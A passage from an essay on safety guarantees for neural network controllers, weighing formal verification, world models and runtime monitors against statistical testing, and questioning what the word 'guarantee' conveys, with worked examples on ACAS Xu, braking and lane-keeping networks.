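A yes-or-no answer is also the same, "violated", for a network that breaks a rule in one corner of the input space and for one that breaks it everywhere. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of 36 ACAS Xu networks violate the rule that "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, but they later judged this behaviour acceptable. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that an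 ACAS Xu network breaks a rule, in this case that "clear of conflict" must not come out as the best advisory. This is close to the probabilistic guarantee that Bensalem and colleagues rank above their own, but it requires specifying how often each input occurs.

The binary view is more convincing when somebody is trying to cause a failure. Suppose a printed pattern makes the network overlook whoever wears it. If nobody wears the pattern today, it adds nothing to the average risk, but it will if someone starts selling jackets with the pattern on them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. He and colleagues reply that engineers can assume a reasonable worst case for whatever people might manipulate and average over the rest, such as the weather. This seems a sensible compromise for a car, although someone has to decide what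 counts as reasonable.

### When the model is wrong

A proof about a model is only as reliable as the model. On a wet road where the braking car loses only 5 m/s every second, it needs 17.6 m to avoid the pedestrian instead of the 12.35 m in the model. The car can therefore hit someone even though the proof is correct.

The steering study seems to contain a real example. The network trained in clear weather left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues attribute these failures to the larger errors at intermediate strengths. But the car drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated error is only 69% of the tolerance in fog and 37% in low sun, so the steering counts as acceptable in conditions where the car failed. This may be because the calculation averages the error over the whole lap, so a drift to the left on one stretch can cancel a drift to the right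 on another.

He and colleagues make the general objection that a model which states its assumptions about a complex environment will either miss rare cases or allow for so much that the resulting bound is useless. Fränzle, in *What constitutes a viable statistical guarantee?*, also considers rigorous modelling elusive for now, because researchers only partly understand why object detectors fail. But he questions whether the statistical alternative is as simple as it seems.

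Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. One is that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most η in each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − η)ⁿ.

With η at one in a million and ten steps per second, that is 96.5% for an hour of driving. To reach the braking certificate's limit of one failure in a billion hours, η would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and showing that from data would be as hopeless as testing the brake directly.

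They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must operate in a world that can be modelled accurately. Even if this is true, it doesn't apply to a braking network, which can kill someone without planning anything.

Their most persuasive reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down. A regulator who reads "loses 8 m/s every second" can ask whether that holds in rain. Simulators that learn the environment from data, which He and colleagues prefer, avoid the need to write out each assumption, but nobody can read their assumptions as one can read a world model's. Random tests on real roads need no simulator, but they still depend on the future resembling the test period. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless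 cars once they are used to them.

A monitor can also check the model's assumptions during use. Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup system to take over when an assumption fails, because just switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. If the braking car detects a wet road and slows to 7 m/s, it needs only 10.4 m to stop. The proof then covers wet roads too, provided the monitor detects the water in time.

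### What people hear in the word

There is also a case against calling any statement with 95% confidence a "guarantee". Someone who buys a car with a safety guarantee will probably expect the brakes to work, and won't expect a 5% chance that the tests were misleading. That buyer won't read the careful definitions in a technical paper, and the definitions may not help even specialists much, since nearly all the students and researchers in the Dutch survey misread confidence intervals.

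Researchers themselves use such words loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a million miles without an intervention show that the failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. That claim has only 63% confidence, and the limit at 95% confidence is three in a million miles. Their definition of "guaranteed safe" also includes an estimate that becomes correct only as computing time grows without limit. After any finite time, such an estimate could be wrong by an unknown amount, whereas a 95% bound has a known error rate. They do say that strong guarantees require more than such an estimate.

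One reply is that testers can choose a confidence level above 95%. For the limit of one failure in 1,000 emergencies, raising the level to 99.9% increases the number of failure-free tests required from 2,995 to 6,905. That is a modest increase for reducing the chance of approving an inadequate brake from 5% to 0.1%. But a higher confidence level doesn't correct for leaving wet roads out of the tests.

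Another reply is that the alternatives mislead too. People may take a "verified" network to be safe everywhere, when the proof covers only a stated set of inputs. Ghalan and colleagues have to explain that "certified" in their paper does not mean approved for road use. A regulator could avoid the problem by stating publicly that the brake may fail in up to one emergency in 1,000, that a brake with a higher failure rate had at most a 5% chance of passing the tests, and that the tests covered dry roads in daylight.
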